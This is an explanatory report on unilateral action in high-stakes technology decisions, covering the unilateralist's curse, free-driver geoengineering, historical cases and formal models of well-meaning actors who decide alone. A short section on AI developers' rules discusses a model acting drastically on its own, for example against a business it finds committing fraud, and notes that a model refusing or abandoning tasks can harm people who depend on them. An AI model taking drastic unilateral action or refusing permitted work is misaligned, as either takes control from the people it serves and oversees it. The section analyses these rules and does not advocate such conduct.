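# Unilateral action in high-stakes technology decisions: what it is, and whether consultation or shared approval reduces catastrophic risk

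## Technology decisions that one actor can take for everyone

Unilateral action in technology is a step taken by one government, company, laboratory or person that affects people who had no say in it. It matters most when the technology is powerful and the step is hard to reverse, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen, cooling the planet or releasing a new species into the wild. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers have asked when such a step counts as unilateral, and whether requiring the actor to consult others or get their agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe.

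*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with three invented cases. In the first, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others build defences, but it could also give somebody a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. In the second, a sports team is planning a surprise birthday party for its coach, and a player who thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach beforehand lets word slip. In the third, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by spraying sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that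 the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

The birthday party has the same structure as the airborne virus and the aerosols, but its stakes are trivial, so any problem that comes from this structure can arise without high stakes. It can also arise without bad motives. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that everybody in these examples wants what is best for all concerned, and that they differ only in their estimates of what that is.

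### Who can act, and who bears the effects

In this report, the *initiative* is the step being decided on, such as the conference disclosure or the aerosol programme. A *capable actor* is a person, organisation or state that can carry out the initiative without anyone else's cooperation. An *affected party* is anyone the initiative affects, whether or not they could carry it out or stop it.

The capable actors and the affected parties are often very different groups. Twenty nations can launch the aerosols and the whole world has to live under them. A handful of laboratory members can disclose the virus, and the people whom it might kill have never heard of the laboratory. Even the coach is an affected party with no way to weigh in, since asking him would spoil the surprise. (The same awkwardness arises with the virus, where a wide consultation might leak the very information at issue.)

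An actor's ability to carry out an initiative also depends partly on its opinion of the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped acquiring them. A nation that thought spraying aerosols was reckless, for example, would probably not have built the aircraft to do it. Supporters can therefore be overrepresented among the actors able to proceed, even before anyone decides whether to do so.

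A decision-maker can err by letting a harmful initiative proceed (a *false approval*) or by blocking a beneficial one (a *false refusal*). The scientist who speaks at the conference risks a false approval, while his colleagues risk a false refusal, because publication might have helped defenders more than attackers. Where any one actor can launch the initiative, false approvals become more likely as the number of actors grows, because only one of them has to overestimate the benefits. This is the "curse" in the 2016 paper's title. Where any one actor can block the initiative, false refusals become more likely in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues' examples of blocking are the Norse myth in which a single giantess kept the god Baldr in the underworld by refusing to weep for him, and the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto.

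### Why the two mistakes are unequal

A court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and few people regard these errors as equally bad. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman uses this comparison to introduce his treatment of *geoengineering*, by which he means cooling the climate with reflective particles. He splits the total penalty for error into two shares, λ for a false approval and 1 − λ for a false refusal. If an initiative has a probability *p* of being harmful, going ahead has an expected penalty of *p*λ, and holding back has an expected penalty of (1 − *p*)(1 − λ). Going ahead has the lower expected penalty only when *p* is smaller than 1 − λ.

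With equal penalties, that means going ahead whenever harm is less likely than not. Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily" by his own account, that doing too much geoengineering should weigh three times as heavily as doing too little. Then λ is 3/4, and any chance of harm above one in four is reason enough to refuse. (He builds a voting rule on the same weights.)

The main reason for unequal weights is irreversibility. A group that decides not to publish the airborne virus can publish it later, but it cannot undo publication, whatever it learns afterward. Economists quantify this benefit of waiting as *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. They trace the concept to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry.

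The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, works through the idea with a forest that a country could permanently clear for farming. The value of the standing forest is uncertain now but will become known if the country waits. Waiting and then preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it yields 140 either way. A country that waits can therefore preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the two cases are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Waiting is then worth 230 on average, and committing now to permanent preservation is worth 190. An analyst who compared only the two permanent options would choose to clear the forest, which is worth 30 less than waiting.

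This is a good argument, but people who invoke it tend to forget two conditions. Waiting must bring new information, as the OECD stresses, and nothing irreversible can happen in the meantime. Climate change clearly fails the second condition, because warming continues while governments wait for better science. The value of waiting is also not always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that this value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than settling ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

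Geoengineering is an imperfect example of irreversible harm. Barrett (2007), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, notes that particles stay in the stratosphere for only a few years, so a country that saw adverse effects could stop, and the damage would pass unless there were some irreversible side effect. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer; Weitzman cites a rule of thumb from climate scientists that about 70 percent of its peak increase over the pre-industrial level would remain after a century of zero emissions. If a sudden release of methane set off rapid warming and the world refused to let anyone cool the planet, the refusal might cause the permanent harm. Weitzman allows that the weights could be reversed in some scenarios, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

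Disclosure of a dangerous virus seems a much stronger case for treating false approval as the worse mistake, because nobody can take the information back. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the problem with deciding alone persists in a milder form even when an initiative is reversible. People waste resources undoing the mistake, harm may occur before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

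### Where the question comes from

The term *unilateralism* comes from foreign policy. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 1926 and defines it as a policy of acting "regardless of outside support or reciprocity". Dictionary.com ties it especially to disarmament, as when a nation gives up its weapons in the hope that others will follow. A state that disarms alone chiefly puts itself at risk, while the actor in the technology cases also puts everyone else at risk, which is a large part of why the older foreign policy debate doesn't carry over directly.

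Economic work on these decisions began with climate change. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the standard example of a free-rider problem, in which each country would like the others to bear the cost, so too little gets done. Schelling (1996) argued in *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering* that putting reflective material in the stratosphere or in orbit would probably not need everyone's participation. Governments would have to decide what to do, how much to do, and who should pay. He suggested that this might turn a very complicated regulatory problem into a familiar argument about sharing costs.

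Barrett was more worried. He argued that if one country can offset every other country's emissions by itself, the hard problem becomes who should decide, rather than how to get somebody to act. In his view, somebody will probably try geoengineering if the country that gains most from it gains more than the whole project costs. The cost estimates he collected included one of about $8 billion a year and one of $1 billion, which the geoengineering researcher David Keith thought optimistic. Barrett compared these with an estimate that climate change would cost the United States the equivalent of about $2.5 billion a year.

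Those numbers are old and less decisive than the argument around them makes them seem. On that estimate of damages, the United States would have reason to go ahead alone at $1 billion a year, but at $8 billion it would need partners whose combined benefits covered the bill. Barrett recognises this possibility and thinks a small group of countries acting together would raise much the same worry. He may well be right, but forming a coalition requires persuading other governments, which a country acting alone doesn't have to do.

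Weitzman named the "free driver" problem, a counterpart to the free rider problem, and had already described it in a working paper (Weitzman, 2012) before the published article. When an action costs almost nothing, whoever wants the most of it sets the level for everyone. If each nation could choose the amount of cooling, the nation that wanted the most would decide, and the others would have to accept it. Weitzman assumes that the others can't undo the cooling. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018) questioned that assumption in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, and analysed whether the threat of a technology that cancels the cooling could restrain a free driver.

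Weitzman's nations disagree because they want different things. One faces failing harvests and another does not, and each may be correct about its own interests. In the 2016 philosophy paper's version of the problem, every actor aims at the common good but makes honest errors in judging it, and harmful initiatives still go ahead too often. Sharing evidence may correct an honest overestimate, but it will do much less about a government that understands the evidence and wants the planet cooler than its neighbours do. Real disputes presumably involve both conflicting interests and honest error, and it can be hard to tell from the outside how much of each.

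### Acting alone and making disasters

What counts as acting alone is a separate question from whether involving other people makes a catastrophe less likely, though the two are easily confused.

The first is harder than it sounds, as two precedents that Barrett discusses show. When he wrote, physicists were building the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe. Some people had raised a remote possibility that its collisions might create a "strangelet", an object that could convert the whole Earth into inert, hyperdense matter. A safety report written for the project's backers found no basis for any conceivable threat. The decision to proceed was made by the 20 European states that then belonged to CERN, the organisation building the collider, together with India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Although these two dozen countries agreed, they were accepting a risk, however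 small, on behalf of all the others, and Barrett asks whether the others should have had a hearing, or even a veto.

The decision about the surviving stocks of smallpox virus was much more inclusive. After the disease was eradicated in 1977, laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples until the only known stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow. In 1998 the World Health Organization polled its 190 members on what to do with them. Russia wanted to keep its samples; Britain, France, Italy and the United States were undecided; the other 74 countries that replied favoured destruction. The United States then decided in favour of keeping its stock. In 1999 the organisation's assembly passed, by acclamation, a compromise that reaffirmed destruction as the eventual goal but let the two countries keep the virus for three more years of research. The reprieve was later extended. Barrett counts this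 as a fortunate outcome, because every country could take part and the process favoured consensus. But the two states that held the virus kept it, although most countries that answered the poll had favoured destroying it. Whether that was a shared decision depends on how much power the other parties need to have, which the plain meaning of "unilateral" does not settle.

Whether a decision was unilateral is a separate question from whether it was catastrophic, because an initiative can have wide approval and still be a disaster. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, reportedly for a touch of home and some hunting. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a scientific review, confirms that a small group of wild rabbits brought from Britain that year led to an invasion of the whole continent. Settlers had been bringing in domestic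 breeds since 1788, but those had spread only locally. Bostrom and colleagues cite Austin as a clear case of one person making a bad decision that many others could have made.

The cane toad, by contrast, was released with wide support. Queensland's sugar scientists introduced it in 1935 to control pests in the cane fields. According to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, the plan had a published scientific paper, international peer review and the endorsement of the country's peak science body. The sugar industry and the Queensland premier promoted it, the release met the quarantine rules, and the Commonwealth government and the prime minister approved it. The publisher's summary of Turvey's *Cane Toads* mentions a lone objector. The toad is now among the world's most invasive species. The case shows that many approvals don't guarantee a good outcome,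 but not that they are useless, because an equally harmful release that officials rejected would have left no damage for historians to study.

An actor who goes ahead alone can also be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though presumably most colleagues with access to the same documents thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues, who propose that actors defer more to one another, concede that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, but they suspect that the successes are easier to remember than the failures.

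Often nobody can tell which kind of case a decision is, even decades later. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was likely to be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

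## What makes an action unilateral

Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat triggered the British bomb project unilaterally. This is true on their definition, but a historian using a different one could fairly disagree. Rotblat needed nobody's help to tell his colleagues about the chain reaction, and the consequences reached far beyond them. But the discovery was his own, so he betrayed no employer's secret, and nobody knows how many of the other physicists who might have noticed the same thing would have objected to his sharing it.

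### Five definitions

People who call an action unilateral usually mean one of five things.

- *Capability*: the actor can carry out the initiative, or spoil it, whether or not anyone else cooperates or objects. An observer would list everything the initiative needs, such as materials, money, skills and permissions, and check whether anybody else controls any of it.
- *Effect*: the initiative imposes costs on parties who did not agree to it. An observer would trace who bears the costs and look for evidence that each of them agreed.
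- *Authority*: the actor exceeds its mandate. An observer would compare the act with the law, licence, contract or office under which the actor operates.
- *Process*: the actor told nobody and asked nobody beforehand. An observer would look for letters, meetings and public notices, and check their dates.
- *Opinion*: most informed peers think the initiative should not go ahead. An observer would find the people who know the relevant facts and poll them.

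The capability definition adapts one from the 2016 paper, in which Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist *situation* as one where each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative "regardless of the cooperation or opposition" of the others. Being in such a situation isn't quite the same as acting unilaterally. Suppose the twenty nations that could spray aerosols hold a vote and abide by the result. Each could still spray alone, so they all remain in a unilateralist situation, but people wouldn't normally call it unilateral if a nation sprayed after winning the vote. And if only one nation could spray, it wouldn't be in a unilateralist situation, because there would be no group of capable actors, even though it would be more alone in its decision than any of the twenty.

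The other four are attempts to define ordinary usage, and writers can easily shift between them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that criticises the 2016 paper, describes unilateral actions as those taken "without the consent of society at large". This is a very demanding form of the effect definition, because society at large has hardly ever consented to anything. The post's examples of beneficial unilateralists include Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Semmelweis was a unilateralist in the sense that most of his peers disagreed with him, and Tubman in the sense that she broke the law, but neither was in a position much like that of a nation deciding whether to cool the planet.

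### Where the definitions go wrong

The definitions differ on seven hard cases. The table shows whether each case counts as unilateral under each definition, assuming that the step harms outsiders in some way.

| Case | Capability | Effect | Authority | Process | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state acts with its own parliament's approval and no other state's | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
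| Three allies, none of whom could manage alone, act against the wishes of the rest | Only as a bloc | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A firm with a licence in one country sells a product that affects every country | Yes, once it has the licence | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| An employee leaks a secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| One signatory refuses to ratify a treaty that needs all of them | Yes | Only if lost benefits count | No | No | Yes |
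| A laboratory publishes a method that rivals would soon have published | Yes | Barely | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Ninety people in a hundred, all guided by one adviser, overrule the other ten | Only as a bloc | Yes | No | No | No |

The authority definition does worst, because it picks out only the leaker. An actor gets its mandate from whoever it answers to, and most of the people with a complaint in the other cases are outside that relationship. A parliament can authorise its own government to cool the planet, but it can't consent on behalf of other countries' citizens. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law may only shift the problem to nations, since the nation with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. A firm seeking a licence could presumably identify that nation and apply there.

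Defining unilateral action as exceeding a mandate correctly counts the leaker as acting unilaterally, but for a poor reason. If the director of the laboratory with the airborne HIV had approved the disclosure, nobody would have exceeded a mandate, yet the danger to everyone outside the laboratory would have been exactly the same. An employer can fairly object to the breach of trust when someone exceeds a mandate, but the rest of the world objects to the danger.

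The process definition is too narrow, because if unilateral action means telling *nobody*, an actor can avoid the label by telling one person. The state in the table asked its parliament and the firm asked its regulator, but neither asked anyone who could speak for foreigners. A stricter definition would have to specify whom the actor should consult and how serious the consultation should be, and most disputes about consultation are over these questions.

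Refusals are also hard to classify under the process definition, because they often come during a consultation. In the early years of the United Nations, the Soviet Union used its Security Council veto to block applications for membership. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Both states acted openly and within the rules, and each could defeat the proposal alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as formally equivalent to acting alone, except that one party can block an action rather than take it.

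That is mathematically correct, but taken literally it would make anyone who withholds consent a unilateralist. A country that refuses to store its neighbours' nuclear waste is protecting itself from a burden, whereas a signatory whose refusal sinks a treaty takes something away from all the others. Under the effect definition, these refusals differ only if lost benefits count as harms, and that requires some view about which benefits the others were entitled to expect. Disputes over vetoes are often about this entitlement, and there may be no neutral way to settle it.

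The effect definition has a more basic defect. It covers almost every decision, because some affected party nearly always disagrees or has no opportunity to agree. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider together, yet their decision was unilateral under this definition, as would be any treaty that imposed burdens on people not yet born. The definition therefore does little to distinguish these joint decisions from that of the lone scientist at the conference.

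It also leaves open what the harm should be compared with. Rotblat correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. One commenter on the LessWrong post argues similarly that if the machine gun's inventor hadn't invented it, somebody else would have done so slightly later. If a step only brings the harm forward by a few months, the actor seems to have added very little harm.

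Every capable actor can use this excuse at once. If five laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and each can truthfully say that one of the other four would have published it anyway, then by this reasoning nobody is responsible for the great harm that publication does. The excuse is also usually exaggerated. Suppose each of the other four has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 59 percent, so a laboratory that goes ahead raises the chance of publication from 59 to 100 percent, which is a substantial contribution even though someone else would probably have published. (The commenter mentions the machine gun mainly as a contrast with inventions that might decide humanity's whole future, where more than the timing is at stake.) What others would have done affects estimates of how much harm an actor caused, but not whether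 the actor decided alone.

### The problem with counting heads

The result of applying the opinion definition depends on who is polled, though the definition may look the most reasonable of the five because the worry about lone actors is largely that they ignore what everybody else can see. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to undertake an initiative favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. The initiative would win a poll only if voting were limited to those three agents. Daniel Ellsberg's leak raises the reverse difficulty, since outsiders might have voted for it even if his colleagues would not.

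Another commenter on the LessWrong post raises a subtler objection. Suppose 90 percent of a population believes in Religion X, and they all get their opinions on some topic from Guru Z. On a naive view, any action Guru Z favors is "multilateral" because most people support it, and any action he dislikes is "unilateral". This would be true even if the other 10 percent worshipped various gods, followed various gurus, and all agreed that Guru Z was wrong this time.

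The commenter draws on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. When forecasters whose views don't usually go together agree, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their forecasts. Suppose a hundred people are deciding on an initiative that is, beforehand, equally likely to be harmful or safe. Ninety favour it because they defer to Guru Z, who judges it safe, and ten dissenters judge it harmful. Guru Z and the dissenters each judge such questions correctly 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each dissenter's verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Guru Z's verdict cancels one of the ten, so the odds that the initiative is harmful are 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38 to 1, even though most of the group favours it.

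Real dissenters are seldom so independent. If all ten had read the same alarming book and simply believed it, they would also count as one opinion, and the odds would be even. So an observer who wants to use opinions as evidence has to find out where people got them, which is much harder than polling.

I would not want to conclude that the ninety people's agreement is worthless, and it isn't.

If ninety people agree to an initiative because they all relied on the same source, each has still accepted the risk on their own behalf, but their agreement is no better a check on whether the initiative is a mistake than one person's would be.

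The objection applies more to headcounts than to the 2016 paper. The commenter fears that people anxious to prevent unilateral action will discourage the dissent that makes agreement informative, and advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Bostrom and colleagues give nearly the same advice, "comply in action, defy in thought".

### A combined test

The capability definition is the best of these, but it is incomplete. It doesn't specify who counts as "the actor" when three allies act together, and it applies equally to trivial personal choices, such as shaving off a beard. The other definitions fill these gaps, and an observer can combine them all into six questions.

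1. Where does the actor end? Anyone who decides only on the actor's own behalf is inside it, so a government and its parliament are one actor as far as other countries are concerned.
2. Could the actor do it alone? Other people's help counts as cooperation only if they knew what the initiative was and might have refused. A chemical company that fills a routine order has not taken part in the decision.
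3. How far do the effects spread beyond the actor?
4. Can anyone undo the effects, and how quickly?
5. Who outside the actor could have stopped the initiative, and did they know about it in time?
6. Whom did the actor ask, and could their answers have changed the plan?

Questions 3 and 4 concern how much is at stake, and the rest concern how far the actor acted alone. These are better kept separate, because a single score would group very different cases together. The player who tells the coach about his birthday party acts entirely alone, but little is at stake. A single score would put him somewhere in the middle, along with large, well-supported projects that carry a serious risk.

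A rough measure of the second matter is the number of outside parties who knew about the initiative in time, had the power to refuse it, and formed their own judgment. If there were none, the action was about as unilateral as possible. The licensed firm had one, its regulator, which may have considered only its own country's citizens. Each of the three allies had two, if any one ally's withdrawal would have ended the plan, so each acted less unilaterally than a single state would have. Countries outside the alliance had no power to refuse, so the action was unilateral towards them but not among the allies. Calling it unilateral without saying towards whom will probably lead to an argument that can't be resolved.

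People can be consulted about a decision without having any power to block it. Every member of the World Health Organization could give its view on the smallpox stocks, but the virus was in American and Russian laboratories, and the other members had no practical way to make the two governments destroy it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a more blatant case, in which five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth also wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, so taking part makes its decision no less unilateral.

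A project can include both unilateral and jointly approved steps, so an observer should also judge each step separately. A gene drive, for example, passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half, which might make wild mosquitoes unable to spread malaria. Bostrom and colleagues note that somebody could act unilaterally by releasing either the organism or the information about how to make it. A laboratory might get every permission needed to release the mosquitoes but have published the method years earlier without asking anyone.

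### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Austin was a private landowner, so the actor is easy to identify as him and the people who worked for him. He needed someone in England to supply the rabbits and a ship to carry them, but the suppliers and crew probably did not see the cargo as a decision about Australia's future, so under the test he could act alone.

The effects spread across the continent. Bostrom and colleagues report that the rabbits destroyed large areas of agricultural land, so other farmers suffered much of the harm. Once the rabbits were breeding in the wild, nobody could reverse the release, and banning further imports would not have helped.

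The colonial authorities could perhaps have forbidden the release if they had known about it and seen a reason to. Bostrom and colleagues mention nobody who gave permission, objected or offered advice. Their account is only a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence, but as they describe it, no outsider both knew about the release and had the power to refuse it. Austin ranks near the top of the scale both for acting alone and for how much was at stake.

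Two of the rejected definitions would not count Austin's action as unilateral. There is no sign that he exceeded any authority, and well-informed graziers polled in 1859 could easily have supported him. Settlers had been bringing in domestic rabbits since 1788 with only local consequences, and Austin himself reportedly said that a few more "could do little harm".

Austin's release of wild rabbits is a slightly awkward example of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues say that many people were in a position to introduce them, but it doesn't follow that many had considered doing it and decided against it. If most of them had never thought about it, Austin was one person free to impose a risk on everybody else, which is a different problem from being the most optimistic judge in a large group.

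### The Progressive's H-bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, published an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. They pieced the mechanism together and argued that the benefits of undermining secrecy outweighed the harm, which included helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the bomb.

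The actor here is the magazine, including its writer and editors. Several of them may have had to approve the article, but they were all deciding for the same publication. They worked out the mechanism themselves, so they didn't need an official to leak it. Publication could have affected everyone whom a new nuclear power might threaten, and no one can withdraw a published idea. The size of the actual effects is much less clear than in the rabbit case, because a government needs far more than an article to build a hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

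The magazine's case differs sharply from Austin's in who could have stopped the action. The United States government learned of the article beforehand and went to court, and in March 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had printed similar information, and the article appeared in November. For about six months, an outside party knew about the planned article, objected to it and had the power to delay it. The magazine fought this restraint rather than seeking it, so the delay hardly counts as consultation, but the magazine's action was still less unilateral than Austin's.

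The lawsuit also shows why authority is a poor test of whether an action is unilateral. The magazine was forbidden to publish in the spring and allowed to in the autumn, though the article posed much the same danger to the rest of the world throughout.

It is harder to say whether someone else would have revealed the secret anyway. The newspaper is evidence that someone would have, but the four governments are evidence against it, because they had been able to reveal the secret for years and hadn't. Probably the group of capable actors had grown to include outsiders who had no stake in keeping quiet. The governments' stake also makes it harder to rely on informed opinion. The governments that knew the mechanism all opposed divulging it, but they all benefited from keeping it to themselves, and the staff complained that such a small circle was making the decisions. Because the four governments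 had the same interest, their refusals may be little more evidence than a single refusal, much like the opinions of Guru Z's followers.

### Rules for AI models

AI developers have begun to publish rules about what their models may do on their own initiative. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 to shape how its Claude models behave, lists among its safe behaviours "Avoiding drastic unilateral actions, preferring more conservative options where possible." The line comes under the heading of not undermining legitimate human oversight, and related rules tell the model to stay within limits that Anthropic, the businesses using the model and its users would approve. This is mainly the authority definition, but some of the reasons behind it concern process and independence, because a model often can't check claims or consult colleagues before it acts, and it may repeat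 one error across many conversations. If a model discovers that a business it works for is committing a massive fraud, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than do something more drastic. The passage doesn't define "drastic" or settle whether an action that all of the model's overseers approve could still be unilateral towards outsiders, though Anthropic's separate rules against causing harm cover some of those cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for ChatGPT's models, also relies on authority, through a chain of command. It also considers reversibility, asking for extra care with actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and it tells the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in August 2026, but the main changes listed there concern other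 subjects. Both companies treat declining or doing nothing as the cautious choice, which is sensible for most tasks but less so where other people's plans depend on the model finishing its part. Anthropic partly acknowledges this, warning that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than either completing it or never starting.

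## Why well-meaning actors who decide alone act too often

Suppose that several well-meaning laboratories could each release the same modified mosquito, and that the release would do slightly more harm than good. Each laboratory estimates the net benefit independently and releases the mosquito if its estimate is positive, so they avoid the harm only if every one of them judges correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues model this with N actors, each of whom can carry out an initiative whose true value is V*, which is positive if the initiative does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Each actor estimates this value as V* plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors. When V* is negative, an actor approves by mistake only if its error is larger than −V*. This has probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. All N actors avoid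 the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one of them goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V* is −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, one actor goes ahead 15.9 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 49.9 percent with four actors, 57.8 percent with five and 96.8 percent with twenty, although each actor is as careful as before. The table gives the chance for other levels of harm.

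| True value V* | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The table measures harm in units of the actors' typical error, so even a catastrophic action may not belong in the bottom row, where even twenty actors would rarely go ahead. An engineered virus that could kill millions belongs in the −1 row if estimates of its net value are typically off by as much as the harm itself. The table also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare, and they may be more common in practice. As N grows, the chance of a false approval approaches certainty unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it.

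Extra actors help when the initiative is good. If its value V* is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 15.9 percent of the time, but five actors would all hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. If any one actor can block the initiative instead, extra actors make it more likely that a good initiative is stopped. Four veto holders would stop an initiative worth +1 in 49.9 percent of cases.

### The most optimistic judge

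A similar problem arises in auctions. Suppose twenty companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each bids its own estimate. If their errors are standard normal, the average of the twenty estimates will typically be off by about 0.22. But the company with the highest estimate wins the field, and that estimate will be too high by 1.87 on average. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. It gets worse with more bidders; with only five, the average overestimate is 1.16.

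Companies that bid for oil fields are likely to learn much more from experience than people who publish dangerous methods. A company that overpays loses its own money, and after a few such losses it will probably bid lower. Somebody who publishes a dangerous method may bear almost none of the harm and may never face a comparable decision again.

Bostrom and colleagues also call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is. The same twenty people can therefore decide well by majority vote but badly when each can act alone. A majority vote follows the opinion in the middle of the group, but when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever most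 favours acting.

### Three ways of holding back

To counter the curse, the 2016 paper proposes the *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, actors in a unilateralist situation who care about the common good should become less likely to undertake or spoil the initiative alone, enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. The principle does not specify how to do this, but Bostrom and colleagues offer three models.

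The obvious remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, which may resolve their disagreement. But talking takes time, may leak a secret (as with the airborne virus), and is impossible if the actors don't know who the others are. It also doesn't always produce agreement. Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's current probabilities (and know that they know them, and so on). But real people often start from different priors, and many still disagree after a thorough briefing.

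Another model requires no communication. A sensible bidder in an auction asks what the oil field is worth *if* everybody else has bid less for it, and lowers the bid accordingly. An actor in a unilateralist situation can do the same. In the paper's example, the true values of initiatives are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so an initiative is as likely to be good as bad before anybody investigates. The errors have the same standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each actor should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

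The threshold is 0.54 with two actors because each must allow for the other's decision to hold back. Since true values and errors vary equally, an actor should first halve its estimate, so an initiative that looks worth 0.54 is really worth 0.27 on average. That would be reason enough for a lone actor to go ahead. But if a second actor follows the same rule, the first actor's choice matters only when the second holds back, because otherwise the initiative happens anyway. The second holds back when its own estimate is below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero, so the first actor has no reason to prefer going ahead. With four actors, the choice matters only when the three others all hold back, which lowers the expected value by 0.5.

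(The formula for this example in Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper, is slightly misleading. It conditions on having the highest estimate but averages over what that estimate is. By itself, having the highest estimate reveals nothing about V*, since each of N identical actors has it with probability 1/N whatever the true value. An actor must also take account of its own estimate, as the separate calculation of the thresholds does.)

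Caution of this kind works less well when the information is crude. In the working paper's example, each actor sees only a green or a red light, which is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five actors and the initiative is equally likely to do good or an equal amount of harm. If they all act on green, a harmful initiative goes ahead 76 percent of the time. The best rule they can all follow separately is to act on a green light with a probability of about 43 percent. Harmful initiatives then go ahead 43 percent of the time and beneficial ones 86 percent. They would do better to let one person decide, because harmful initiatives would then go ahead 25 percent of the time and beneficial ones 75 percent.

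Letting one person decide is an example of the third model, in which actors defer to others in what they do but keep their own opinion about the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to undertake the initiative does so if and only if they think its value is positive, and everyone else leaves it alone. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but the rule leaves only one person whose mistake can start the initiative.

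The next table applies the paper's assumptions to four actors. The last column averages the payoff over all initiatives, good and bad.

| Rule | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 goes ahead | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a positive estimate | 49.9% | 99.9% | 0.233 |
| Tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.282 |
| Everyone acts only on an estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% | 0.327 |
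| The four average their estimates | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.357 |
| Nobody ever errs | 0% | 100% | 0.399 |

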